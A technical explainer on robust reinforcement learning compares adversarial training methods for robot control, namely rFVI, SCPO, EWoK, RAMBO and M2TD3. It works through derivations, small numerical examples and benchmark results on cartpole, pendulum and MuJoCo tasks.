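The parameter formula comes from Theorem 3 in the paper and its proof. The ∂/∂x in the first term of the paper's summary table is a misprint for ∂/∂θ.

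When the disturbance is applied to the agent's actions, multiplying by Bᵀ converts the gradient over states, ∇V, into a gradient over motor commands. The agent's best action depends on the same vector, Bᵀ∇V. If the action cost is quadratic and equal for all motors, the disturbance points in exactly the opposite direction to the agent's action.

The observation case models a sensor error differently from OACN and OAAN. The true state is x + δ while the agent acts on x, so the formula measures how much the dynamics at the true state differ from those at the perceived state. It contains no derivative of the policy, so it does not measure how a false reading changes the agent's action.

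The closed forms for observation and parameter disturbances are approximations even in continuous time. Shrinking Δt removes the error from the curvature of V, but not the error from the curvature of the dynamics. A parameter that is 15% off stays 15% off however short the time step, and the formula treats its effect as linear over that whole range. Lutter and colleagues could solve for the agent's action u only by also assuming that the disturbance barely changes B. In effect, the agent and the adversary choose at the same time and cannot react to each other.

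### Why the limit determines the formula

The energy bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε limits the entries of δ jointly, as in EACN, and the worst δ is then a rescaled copy of −z.

When each parameter has its own range, the limits form a box, and each term of the predicted change z₁δ₁ + z₂δ₂ + … can be minimized separately. Only the sign of each zᵢ matters, as in the fast gradient sign method. If the vectors m and w hold the midpoints and half-widths of the ranges, the rule is δ = m − w · sign(z), with the product taken entry by entry.

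For example, if two parameters have sensitivities of 2 and 0.1, an energy bound with ε = 1 gives δ ≈ (−0.999, −0.050), which barely changes the second parameter. A box from −1 to 1 gives (−1, −1), which moves the second parameter to its limit although this adds only 0.1 to a predicted fall of 2.

Lutter and colleagues bounded the energy of disturbances to states, actions and observations because engineers often describe noise in these quantities as Gaussian, with a known average energy. For parameters they used a box, which limits each one separately, in this case to ±15%, a common allowance for measurement error. A box also avoids combining different units, such as kilograms and metres, in a single norm.

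### A spring with uncertain stiffness

The state of a mass on a spring has two entries, position x₁ and velocity x₂. Velocity is the rate of change of position, and the acceleration is −θx₁ + u, where θ is the stiffness of the spring and u is the agent's push. In this example, the mass is at x₁ = 0.5 and moves outwards at x₂ = 1. The value gradient there is (−2, −1), so V falls if the mass gets farther out or faster.

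Stiffness affects only the acceleration, and ∂ẋ/∂θ = (0, −x₁) = (0, −0.5). The sensitivity is

z = 0 × (−2) + (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5

A stiffer spring would improve V here because the spring is slowing the mass down. The adversary therefore lowers the stiffness θ from its nominal value of 4 to 3.4, the lower bound of the ±15% range. This weakens the spring's contribution to the acceleration from −2 to −1.7, so V's rate of change is 0.3 per second less favourable than at the nominal stiffness. The linear formula is exact here because the acceleration is linear in θ.

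When the mass passes the same position on its way back, its state is (0.5, −1). If V is the negative of the energy of the mass and spring, −2x₁² − ½x₂², which matches the gradient above, its gradient at this state is (−2, 1). The sensitivity is then −0.5, so the adversary raises θ to 4.6. The adversary thus makes the spring soft while the mass moves out and stiff while it comes back. Without any push from the agent, the mass would return to the centre with 35% more energy than it had when it left.

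No real spring does this. A spring with constant stiffness returns exactly the energy it took in, even if its stiffness differs from the value assumed in the model. An adversary that can choose a new θ at each instant is therefore harsher than any single measurement error within the same ±15%. Rectangular uncertainty sets have the same problem.

### Tests on a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum

rFVI uses these formulas to train a value network. For each state in a data set, it computes the agent's best action and all four disturbances from the current ∇V, simulates a short stretch of motion, and adds up the reward and the value at the end. It then fits the network to these totals and repeats the process. For the state, action and observation disturbances, the strength varies randomly over time so that the agent does not adapt to one fixed worst case.

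Lutter and colleagues tested the trained agents on two machines. In the cartpole, a motor moves a cart along a track, and a 127 g pendulum hangs from the cart on a free hinge. In the Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm with a 24 g pendulum at its end. On both, the agent has to swing the pendulum up and balance it. Lutter and colleagues compared rFVI with cFVI, the same algorithm without an adversary, and with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods: PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They trained these three with and without domain randomization.

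*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, gives the total rewards on the unmodified systems. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The percentages show how often the agent completed the task on the real machine. In simulation, all the agents in the table always completed it.

| Method | Simulated cartpole | Simulated Furuta pendulum | Real cartpole | Real Furuta pendulum |
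|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFVI | −27.1 | −41.3 | −74.1 (100%) | −278.0 (100%) |
| cFVI | −24.2 | −27.7 | −143.7 (73%) | −82.1 (100%) |
| SAC with randomization | −24.2 | −28.1 | −296.4 (40%) | −92.3 (100%) |
| DDPG with randomization | −27.2 | −32.1 | −318.1 (0%) | −156.7 (100%) |
| PPO with randomization | −44.8 | −48.5 | −143.8 (40%) | −80.6 (100%) |

In simulation, rFVI earned less reward than cFVI on both systems. On the Furuta pendulum, the difference came from the state part of the reward, which was −37.0 for rFVI and −22.3 for cFVI. The action cost was slightly lower for rFVI, at 4.8 against 5.9. Lutter and colleagues expected rFVI to earn less because planning for the worst case makes an agent cautious.

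On the real cartpole, rFVI had the highest reward and never failed. The main errors were friction and play in the gears, which the randomized simulations did not include. When the cart sticks, a small force does not move it. cFVI pushed hard enough to free the cart only after the pendulum had tipped some way, so the cart kept swinging around the centre of the track. rFVI reacted to small deviations with nearly full force and kept the cart centred.

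The researchers then attached small weights to the pendulums, or to the opposite side of the hinge to imitate a lighter pendulum. rFVI earned the highest state reward on both machines, and its best runs looked almost the same with every weight. It failed slightly more often on the cartpole when the pendulum was heavier. On the Furuta pendulum, cFVI failed several swings before succeeding once the added weight reached 3 g, an eighth of the pendulum's own mass. The other agents' movements became much more erratic with added weights, even after domain randomization.

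The strong reactions were a drawback on the Furuta pendulum, where the motor chattered, switching rapidly between large torques in opposite directions while it balanced the pendulum. About 90% of rFVI's action cost arose during balancing, compared with 10% for cFVI, which explains rFVI's poor total of −278.0. Lutter and colleagues attribute the chattering to short delays in the control loop and the pendulum's very low friction. None of the four disturbances represents a delay, and training against them made the agent more sensitive to timing even though it became less sensitive to mass.

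The comparison with cFVI is the best evidence that the adversary helps, because the two algorithms otherwise share a model, a network design and a way of choosing states. The lead over PPO, SAC and DDPG is harder to attribute to the adversary, because cFVI, which has none, was already about as robust as these methods with domain randomization, even though it trained on one fixed model. Lutter and colleagues explain this by its training states, which cover the whole range of positions and speeds instead of the paths an agent takes.

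### When the adversary prevents learning

The choice of training states mattered even more for rFVI. The offline version described so far draws its states uniformly from the whole range. Lutter and colleagues also tried an online version, which learns from the states the current agent visits. With the same limits on the disturbances, the online version failed to learn the swing-up on either system, even in simulation. Online cFVI learned both simulated tasks, so the adversary caused the failure.

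The offline version trains on upright states from the start. The network learns that these states are good, and each round of fitting spreads this information to the states from which the agent can reach them. The online version has to get the pendulum upright before it can learn the same thing, and the adversary stopped it from getting there. Because torque reduced the reward and seemed to achieve nothing, the agent often ended up not moving at all.

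Online rFVI did learn when the disturbances were weaker, with up to 30% of the original limits on the cartpole task but only up to 10% on the more sensitive Furuta pendulum. The offline version solved the task at full strength, so the task was not impossible. PPO and most other actor-critic methods also learn from states that the agent visits, so a critic-guided attack during training can cause the same failure. An attack that a fully trained agent could withstand may be far too strong for one that has just started training. Lutter and colleagues suggest biasing exploration towards optimism.

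### The formulas need a differentiable model

The critic is enough to compute the worst state disturbance, because the formula for δ contains only ∇V. The formula for action disturbances also contains B, and those for observation and parameter disturbances contain derivatives of f and B. rFVI requires the complete model to compute the agent's actions and simulate the motion. For a pendulum or a robot arm, engineers can write down the equations and measure the parameters. But in a traffic simulator, other cars may change lanes as soon as a gap exceeds some threshold, and the derivative does not capture that jump.

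Without derivatives, a developer can estimate the parameter sensitivities by running the simulator from the same state with slightly different parameter values and comparing the critic's outputs for the resulting states. This takes at least one extra simulation per parameter at every step and doesn't solve the exploration problem. The offline version avoids that problem by sampling the whole state space, which is practical for the four state variables of a cartpole but not for a system with dozens.

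## Attacks on transitions: worse next states and worse odds

The critic can guide an attack on transitions even without a differentiable model, because it can rate the states that might follow an action. Suppose the agent on the motorway starts to change lane. An attacker can change the state in which the manoeuvre ends, for example by placing the next car a little closer, or keep the possible outcomes the same and make the bad ones more likely. Developers who only have recorded data can learn a model of the environment and train it to predict bad outcomes wherever the data don't rule them out.

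### A worst case that exists only in the training target

Actor-critic methods that learn Q train it with the Bellman equation. After the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γV(s′). Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, replaced V(s′) with the lowest value within distance ε of s′:

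target = r + γ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of V(s′ + δ)

State-Conservative Policy Optimization (SCPO) uses the perturbed state s′ + δ only to calculate the target. The agent continues from s′, and the program stores this ordinary transition. SCPO therefore needs no environment modifier M or write access to the simulator. In principle, a developer could use it on a physical robot, which would be dangerous to push into a worse state at every step.

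The target still describes an environment attack, because V(s′ + δ) is the expected return of an agent that is actually in the perturbed state and observes it correctly.

### From moving probability to moving a state

Kuang and colleagues derived this target from a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set uses the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions over next states is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the nominal environment always leads to the same state, moving all of the probability by 0.1 m gives a distance of 0.1 m, and so does moving a tenth of it by 1 m.

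The robust Bellman equation needs the lowest expected value over all distributions P̃ within Wasserstein distance ε of the nominal distribution P. Searching through distributions directly is impractical when there is a continuum of states. Duality theory turns the search into one over states:

min over P̃ of E[V(s′)] = max over λ ≥ 0 of ( E over s̃ from P of [ min over s′ of ( V(s′) + λd(s′, s̃) ) ] − λε )

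Here d is the distance between two states and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each nominal next state s̃, the attacker looks for the state s′ that minimizes the sum of its value and λ times its distance from s̃. Maximizing over λ sets the penalty so that the average distance stays within the attacker's budget.

During training, the algorithm has only one sampled next state for each transition. Kuang and colleagues show that if V and the distance are both convex in s′, the right-hand side for that sample equals the lowest value of V within distance ε of the sample. This gives the SCPO target.

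The convexity assumption is strong. Kuang and colleagues note that it can hold for tasks of finite length with linear, deterministic rewards, transitions and policies, but that it does not hold in general. It fails for the mass on a spring, where V = −2x₁² − ½x₂² is concave.

SCPO can underestimate the damage an attacker could do near a cliff. Suppose V is 10 within 1 m of the agent's next position and 0 beyond that, and ε is 0.1 m. Every state within 0.1 m has a value of 10, so SCPO predicts no damage. An attacker with the full Wasserstein set can move a tenth of the probability over the edge, which lowers the expected value to 9. Kuang and colleagues note more generally that a distribution can be close to a deterministic outcome in Wasserstein distance and still have a small chance of ending far away. SCPO and the Wasserstein problem agree if the uncertainty set contains only deterministic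 transitions.

### Why the targets converge

SCPO's targets depend on the critic, which the algorithm trains on those same targets. For a fixed policy, Kuang and colleagues prove that repeating the update leads to a unique solution because the update is a contraction. Suppose two critics differ by at most D in every state. Their lowest values within the same ε-ball also differ by at most D, and averaging over next states cannot increase the difference. Multiplying by γ then reduces it to at most γD. With γ = 0.99, 100 updates reduce the largest possible disagreement to about 37% of its original size. (The printed proof drops the factor γ in its last step.)

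In practice, finding the exact minimum for every transition takes too long. Kuang and colleagues use the first-order approximation that also underlies EACN, but they limit each entry of δ separately to between −ε and ε. The lowest value is then approximately

V(s′) − ε‖∇V(s′)‖₁

where ‖∇V‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the earlier motorway gradient, (3, −4), and ε = 0.05, the predicted fall is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. EACN's Euclidean budget gave 0.25.

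The contraction proof does not cover this approximation. Two critics can have almost the same values everywhere but very different slopes, so their targets can differ by more than the critics do.

The penalty steers the agent away from states where a small shift would greatly reduce the value. Suppose one action leads to a state with a value of 10 and a gradient sum of 100, and another leads to a state with a value of 9.8 and a gradient sum of 10. With ε = 0.005, the penalized values are 9.5 and 9.75, so the agent prefers the second action. Even a tiny ε can change the policy, because the penalties accumulate over time. If the penalty is a constant c at every step, the value of an action falls by cγ/(1 − γ), or 99c when γ = 0.99.

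### Tests with heavier and more slippery robots

Kuang and colleagues added the penalty to the SAC algorithm when training both the critic and the actor. They tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running robot called HalfCheetah and a double pendulum on a cart. They divided each observation feature by its standard deviation, so their ε of 0.005 lets each feature shift by 0.5% of its usual spread. They searched for this value on the hopper and kept it for the other robots.

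For each task, Kuang and colleagues trained five agents with the nominal mass and friction. They then changed one of these parameters and averaged the return over 160 episodes at each setting. In the changed environments, SCPO agents had higher returns than ordinary SAC agents and, in most tasks, than agents trained against a learned adversary that disturbed their actions. In the nominal environment, SCPO matched ordinary SAC, while training against the learned adversary reduced performance in several tasks. The returns were published as curves without a table, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gain.

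They also ran each task 100,000 times with mass and friction drawn from bell curves whose standard deviations were 10% to 30% of the nominal values. SCPO's returns were more concentrated at the high end for the hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah. On the double pendulum, the two methods gave similar results because only extreme changes affected performance there.

Agents trained with domain randomization of mass coped well with new masses but poorly with new friction, and the reverse was true for agents trained with randomized friction. SCPO agents coped with both changes, although neither mass nor friction had varied during their training. This is good evidence that the penalty helps against changes nobody anticipated, but it does not show that SCPO beats randomizing both parameters, which a developer who suspected that both might change could easily do.

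The gradient calculation increased training time by about 32%. On the hopper, 1,000 training steps took 22.8 seconds instead of 17.3.

### Making bad outcomes more likely

SCPO moves the next state, possibly to one that the environment would never produce. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, kept the possible next states and changed their probabilities. Their method is called EWoK, for "estimated worst kernel" ("kernel" is another word for the transition function). It multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor that shrinks as its value rises:

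P̃(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−V(s′)/κ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The temperature κ, which has nothing to do with the κ of H-infinity control, sets the strength of the attack. Take a lane change with three possible outcomes and κ = 5:

| Outcome | V | Nominal probability | Probability × exp(−V/5) | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.30 |
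| Stuck beside a lorry | 6 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.37 |

The expected value falls from 7.8 to about 5.0. With κ = 100 it would fall only to 7.7, and with κ = 1 the probability of a collision would be 99%. Since only the ratio V/κ matters, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving κ.

The exponential comes from limiting the attack by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P̃/P) over the attacked distribution. The divergence is zero if the attacker changes nothing, and infinite if the attacker gives any probability to an outcome that was impossible before. To find the lowest expected value with a divergence of at most ε, Wang and colleagues introduce a multiplier κ for the limit and another, μ, for the condition that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P̃(s′) to zero gives

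V(s′) + κ( ln(P̃(s′)/P(s′)) + 1 ) + μ = 0

and solving for P̃ gives the formula above. In the lane-change example, the attack uses a KL budget of about 0.31.

For a fixed ε, the right κ would differ for each state and action. Wang and colleagues use one κ throughout, which penalizes changes to the probabilities at a fixed rate. The probabilities hardly change when all next states have similar values, but they change a lot when one is far worse than the others. The penalized disturbance in Morimoto and Doya's game behaves the same way.

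### Choosing from repeated samples

The formula needs probabilities, which most simulators do not report. Wang and colleagues work around this by sampling:

1. The agent chooses action a in state s.
2. The simulator carries out the same step N times from s, which gives N possible next states.
3. The program computes V for each of them and draws one, with odds proportional to exp(−V/κ).
4. The agent continues from that state, and the program stores the transition as if it were an ordinary one.

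Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the stored transitions as long as some network supplies V. The attack uses only the critic's output, not its gradient, so it also works when features change abruptly, such as when a car appears or disappears. The simulator produces every state the agent visits, so the attack cannot create an impossible one.

The worst odds depend on V, and V should be the value under those worst odds. Wang and colleagues show that alternating between updating the odds and updating V converges. If V is computed exactly after each update of the odds, each round multiplies the gap to the true worst-case value by at most γ. Their algorithm only approximates this, because it trains a neural network critic while the odds are changing.

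Drawing only N samples limits how often the attack can cause a rare disaster. Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.001 and a value of 0, and every other outcome has a value of 10. With κ = 1, the formula raises the collision's probability to 96%. But ten samples include a collision only about 1% of the time, so the attack can choose one at most that often. In general, an attack that draws N samples can raise an outcome's probability at most N-fold.

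The attack also has no effect on a deterministic simulator, where all N samples are the same. Wang and colleagues therefore added noise to their nominal environments. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they added it to the cart's position. For a two-legged walker, noise in the state could have produced a physically invalid pose, so they added it to the motor commands, which means the attack amounts to picking harmful motor noise.

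### What reweighting achieved

Wang and colleagues first checked the method on a small grid with a cliff, for which they could compute the exact answer. The agent moved in the intended direction 90% of the time, in the opposite direction 2% of the time and to each side 4% of the time. The best policy for these odds is to walk along the edge, the shortest route. With N = 5 and κ = 0.4, the agent learned to keep away from the edge, and its policy closely resembled the best one for the computed worst odds.

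In Cartpole, agents were trained under the nominal settings and then tested with different noise, masses, pole lengths or gravity. Pole lengths ranged from half to ten times the nominal length. Agents trained with reweighting kept more of their performance than ordinary agents. They also outperformed agents trained with domain randomization, even though those agents were trained separately for each parameter, with that parameter varied during training. The results come from 40 training runs with one learning algorithm and 20 with another.

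The walker had to stand, walk or run. Reweighting clearly helped when Wang and colleagues added a constant bias to the motor noise, and it generally helped when they changed the joint damping or the length of the thigh or torso. In the running task, it somewhat reduced the reward in the nominal environment. These physical changes do not fit the KL set used in the theory, so the theorems do not guarantee the improvement seen in the experiments.

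For the walker, N was 10 and κ was 0.2. Training took about an hour longer than the usual five or six hours. The increase was small because the simulator was fast, and ten samples per step would add much more time with a slow one. Very small samples gave little benefit, but larger ones did not always improve the result.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same exponential formula to observation attacks. It reweights the false observations that an attacker could show the agent, giving more weight to those that lead the agent to choose actions with a low Q in the true state. A program can generate candidate observations by itself, so this version needs no repeated simulation steps. The method trains a network to produce observations with the reweighted odds, using experience that the agent has already collected.

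They then tested the agents against several attacks and recorded each agent's lowest average score. On HalfCheetah, the reweighted agent scored 3,584, compared with −51 for ordinary SAC and 2,026 for SAC with only a penalty for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the corresponding scores were 2,757, −1,953 and 68. The reweighted agents in these two tasks also used the penalty, so comparing them with the penalty alone is fairer. On the walker, the reweighted agent scored 4,981, slightly below the 5,180 for the penalty alone. The reweighted agent also did worse than ordinary SAC on HalfCheetah when there was no attack, scoring 5,881 against 10,985.

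### Training a dynamics model against the agent

Hospitals and factories may have records of past decisions but no simulator, and letting an agent experiment there could be dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning trains agents on a fixed dataset, such as these records. One approach fits a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward, and trains the agent on its predictions. The model is unreliable for actions that are rare in the dataset, and the agent may learn to exploit its errors. For example, it might learn a manoeuvre that earns a high predicted reward only because the dataset has no examples of it failing.

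In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) introduced RAMBO, an algorithm that trains the model to reduce the agent's return while still predicting the recorded transitions accurately. The model can change little in situations that the data cover well. In other situations it becomes pessimistic, which discourages the agent from entering them.

Let φ stand for the weights of the model T. The derivative of the agent's expected return with respect to these weights is

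∇V = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log T(s′, r | s, a) ]

where the average covers the situations that the agent encounters inside the model, each discounted by how late it occurs. The first bracket compares one predicted outcome with the average outcome of the same action. Moving the weights against this gradient makes better-than-average outcomes less likely and worse ones more likely. V and Q come from the critic that already trains the agent.

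In the lane-change example, ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, the average value is 7.8, so the brackets for the three outcomes are 2.2, −1.8 and −7.8. If the model stores one score per outcome and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the gradient for each score is the bracket times the outcome's probability: 1.32, −0.54 and −0.78. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.36, 0.46 and 0.17, and lowers the expected value to 6.4. EWoK goes directly to the worst odds for a given κ, whereas RAMBO approaches worse odds in small steps and balances each step against fitting the data.

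RAMBO's networks predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the expected V(s′) with respect to the predicted mean of s′ equals the average of ∇V(s′) around that mean. RAMBO therefore shifts its predictions against the value gradient, as EACN shifts the simulator's state. It estimates this direction from sampled values, so it does not need to differentiate the critic.

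The full loss adds the usual term for fitting the data:

loss = λV − E over the dataset of [ log T(s′, r | s, a) ]

The weight λ is a fixed setting here, unlike the λ in the Wasserstein formula, and was 0.0003 in most runs. Rigter and colleagues found that a much larger weight made training unstable and could drive Q to extremely negative values, while a much smaller one changed the model too slowly to matter.

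Training starts by fitting seven networks to the data and keeping the best five. The algorithm then repeatedly generates imagined runs of two or five steps from recorded states, trains the agent on an equal mix of real and imagined transitions, and updates the model against the new policy.

An earlier theoretical result by Uehara and Sun supports the approach. If the uncertainty set includes every model that fits the dataset closely enough, it contains the true environment with high probability, so the agent's return in the worst of these models is a lower bound on its return in the true environment. The guarantee requires finding the worst model, which RAMBO's alternating gradient steps may not do.

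### The environment as a player with its own policy

RAMBO's gradient has the same form as the policy gradient that trains ordinary agents. A dynamics model assigns probabilities to next states, much as a policy assigns them to actions, so it acts as the policy of an opponent whose actions are the next states.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, derived this adversary's policy gradient for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let ξ be a set of numbers that determines the transition function. In terms of rewards, their result is

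∇V(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Σ over s′ of (r + γV(s′)) ∇P(s′ | s, a) ]

with both gradients taken with respect to ξ, and the average covering the states and actions that the agent visits from s₀ on. Because ∇P equals P∇log P, this is RAMBO's formula without the subtracted Q, which does not change the average. Li and colleagues work with costs, so their adversary climbs the gradient, while an adversary that lowers rewards descends it.

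Their version matters because ξ can influence many transitions. If ξ is the friction of the road, the formula adds up its effect on every bend and braking manoeuvre, and the adversary must choose one friction value for all of them. SCPO and EWoK instead choose a separate disturbance for each transition, as rectangular sets allow.

This consistency makes the worst case harder to find. Li and colleagues' deterministic gradient method can get as close as desired to the worst environment when the set is rectangular, but otherwise its error depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. They also give a randomized method that finds the worst environment for any convex set of values of ξ, though they describe it as inefficient.

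### RAMBO's results on recorded data

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. They used four datasets each for the hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah, recorded by agents of different skill. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. RAMBO's scores on the twelve datasets totalled 826.2, compared with 773.0 for the best competing method. Without the adversarial updates, the total was 694.4, so the updates added an average of 11 points per dataset.

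The results behind this average varied widely. On four of the twelve datasets, RAMBO did best with an adversarial weight of zero, meaning that the model was not adversarial. RAMBO also did poorly on data that included expert behaviour. On the walker data of this kind, it scored 68.3, while a simpler method that stays close to the recorded actions scored 110.1. Across six maze tasks, RAMBO scored a total of 67.0, compared with 378.0 for the best method without a dynamics model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that agents trained inside a model are too aggressive in the mazes and run into walls.

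The headline total was also higher because Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset and reported the one that performed best in the real environment. When they chose the setting from the training data alone, the total fell to 785.5, still slightly ahead of the competing methods.

A small experiment suggests that making the model pessimistic gradually helps. On a task with a single decision, RAMBO earned 1.49 on average over 20 runs, compared with 1.41 for COMBO, a method that directly lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions. COMBO's penalties created local peaks in Q where the policy got stuck. RAMBO's model starts out neutral and becomes pessimistic over time, so the agent can find good actions first. Online rFVI instead faced full-strength disturbances from the start.

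These tests measure how well an agent learns from limited data about an unchanging environment, not how it copes with a heavier body or a more slippery floor. Rigter and colleagues name robustness in online training as future work. Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) cite RAMBO but designed their own method to work without a model or recorded data. They describe model errors and data collection as problems under active study.

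### Choosing between the methods

| | SCPO | EWoK | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | The next state's value in the training target | The odds of the possible next states | The predictions of a learned model |
| What it takes from the critic | The gradient at the next state | The value of each sampled next state | The value of a predicted outcome, compared with the average |
| What the developer needs | Ordinary interaction with the environment | A simulator that can repeat a step from the same state | A fixed dataset |
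| Can it use states that the environment never produces? | Yes, in the calculation | No | Yes, inside the model |
| Tested in changed environments? | Yes | Yes | No |

SCPO is the easiest to add to an existing training program because it changes only the formulas for the critic and the actor. But the agent never experiences the perturbed states, so the training data doesn't directly correct errors in the critic's slope. Under EWoK, the agent experiences the bad outcomes and learns what follows them, but the developer needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and the environment must have some randomness.

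With a fixed dataset, the developer can neither repeat a step nor collect new experience. A learned model removes the first restriction because the developer can sample the same step from it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues propose combining EWoK with such a model for this reason. The agent would then face the worst outcomes that the model can generate, but its training would still omit any danger absent from both the data and the model.

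## Critics that take the environment's parameters as input

A developer can give the critic the environment's parameters, such as mass and friction, as extra input and let it learn from experience how they affect the return. The critic's gradient can then show which of them to change. An ordinary critic lacks this input, so it gives the same value to a heavy robot and a light one in the same pose. Randomizing the mass during training does not help, because the critic then learns an average over the masses. Lutter and colleagues instead found the worst parameters by differentiating a model of the dynamics, but many simulators do not provide the derivatives this requires.

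### One set of parameters for a whole episode

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, trained simulated robots for the worst parameters within a given range. Their algorithm, M2TD3, learns a critic Q(s, a, ω), where ω is a vector of parameters such as friction and torso mass (θ in the control formulas above). It extends TD3, an actor-critic method whose policy μ outputs a single action for each state. The program picks a new ω before each episode, keeps it until the episode ends, and stores it with every transition. The critic's training target is

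r + γQ(s′, μ(s′), ω)

with the same ω as in the value being updated. Only the critic receives ω. The agent has to act without knowing the friction, as it would on a real floor that nobody has measured.

A constant ω describes, for example, robots from one production line that differ slightly, or a single robot that wears out slowly. It also prevents the adversary from making a spring soft on the way out and stiff on the way back. A related method, M3DDPG, allows such switching because its target picks a new worst ω at every step. Tanabe and colleagues compared M3DDPG with a version of their constant-ω method built on the same base algorithm, DDPG, and their version had the better worst-case return in 17 of 19 tasks. The parameters stayed constant in these tests, so M3DDPG had been trained for a harsher attack than the one in the tests.

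Schott and colleagues (2026) give the critic a different extra input, the size of the attack, and use it to decide how strong each perturbation should be.

### Searching for the worst parameters

To rate a candidate ω̂, M2TD3 draws 100 states from its stored experience and averages the critic's output over them:

J(ω̂) = average of Q(s, μ(s), ω̂)

It then moves ω̂ a small step against the gradient of J with respect to ω̂, and moves the actor's weights in the direction that raises J. Backpropagation through the critic computes both gradients, so the simulator does not need to be differentiable. It only has to let the program set ω before an episode.

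Methods with a learned adversary usually train the agent and the adversary in turn. Tanabe and colleagues use a small example to show how this can fail. The agent chooses x to maximize y² − x² + cxy, and the adversary chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. With c = 4, the agent's best reply is x = 2y and the adversary's is y = −2x. Starting from y = 1, their successive choices are 2, −4, −8 and 16, which move away from the solution. If both instead take small gradient steps at the same time, they converge to the solution, and with a step size of 0.1 their distance from it shrinks by about 11% per step.

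Stopping each side's training early reduces the problem. But the critic in these methods does not receive the environment's parameters ω, so its estimates become outdated whenever the adversary changes. M2TD3's critic takes ω as input, so it gives a separate estimate for each ω and can evaluate a new candidate immediately.

Gradient descent can still stop at a local minimum. Suppose a robot does badly on very slippery floors and even worse on very rough ones. A search that starts at medium friction may move to the slippery end and never reach the rough one.

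M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each update, it finds the candidate with the lowest J, trains the actor against it, and moves only that candidate. It replaces a candidate with a random one if another lies within 0.1 of it, or if the candidate has been the worst in at most 5% of recent updates. When the HalfCheetah robot ran on floors with friction between 0.1 and 4, the friction that gave the lowest return shifted among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. M2TD3 trained against values near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and near 0.5 later, so the search followed the worst case at least roughly.

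To rate the candidates, the critic also needs experience from the whole range of ω. For the first 100,000 steps, the program draws ω uniformly. After that, it draws mostly near the recent worst candidates, and the spread around them narrows during the first half of training. Tanabe and colleagues also add noise to ω in the critic's target so that similar parameters receive similar values, which should make the critic's slope more reliable.

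SoftM2TD3, a variant of M2TD3, searches the same way but trains the actor against a weighted average of all five candidates. Each candidate's weight is roughly the share of recent updates in which it was the worst. At the start, the weights are equal and the method resembles domain randomization over five settings. If one candidate is later the worst almost every time, the method nearly matches M2TD3. Misidentifying the worst candidate does less harm than in M2TD3 because the agent still trains on the others.

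### Worst-case and average return in MuJoCo

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo robots, varying one to three parameters in each. The ranges were wide. In a task where the agent balanced a pole on a cart, the pole's mass ranged from 1 to 31, compared with a standard value of 4.9. They trained ten agents with each method on every task.

The test ran each agent for 30 episodes at every combination of ten equally spaced values per parameter, up to 1,000 combinations in total. The worst-case return is the lowest average return at any combination, and the average return is the mean across all combinations. The test does not use the critic, so it checks the search independently. However, a grid can miss a bad setting between two of its points.

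The comparison included ordinary TD3 trained at the standard parameters, TD3 with domain randomization, and RARL, whose learned adversary normally applies forces but here chose ω. Each table cell gives the worst-case return followed by the average return.

| Task and varied parameters | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | M2TD3 | SoftM2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: pole mass | 24 / 734 | 318 / 932 | 153 / 421 | 822 / 966 | 653 / 917 |
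| Ant: torso and one leg mass | 1,590 / 2,280 | 1,640 / 6,320 | −1,770 / −1,000 | 4,130 / 5,440 | 3,920 / 5,560 |
| Walker: friction | 680 / 3,120 | 2,190 / 3,590 | 90 / 150 | 2,830 / 3,700 | 3,020 / 3,510 |
| HalfCheetah: friction and two masses | −610 / 2,470 | 1,090 / 5,540 | −810 / −210 | 930 / 3,790 | 1,530 / 4,020 |
| HalfCheetah: friction, smaller range | 30 / 3,730 | 6,760 / 8,110 | −520 / −420 | 5,270 / 6,000 | 5,070 / 6,040 |

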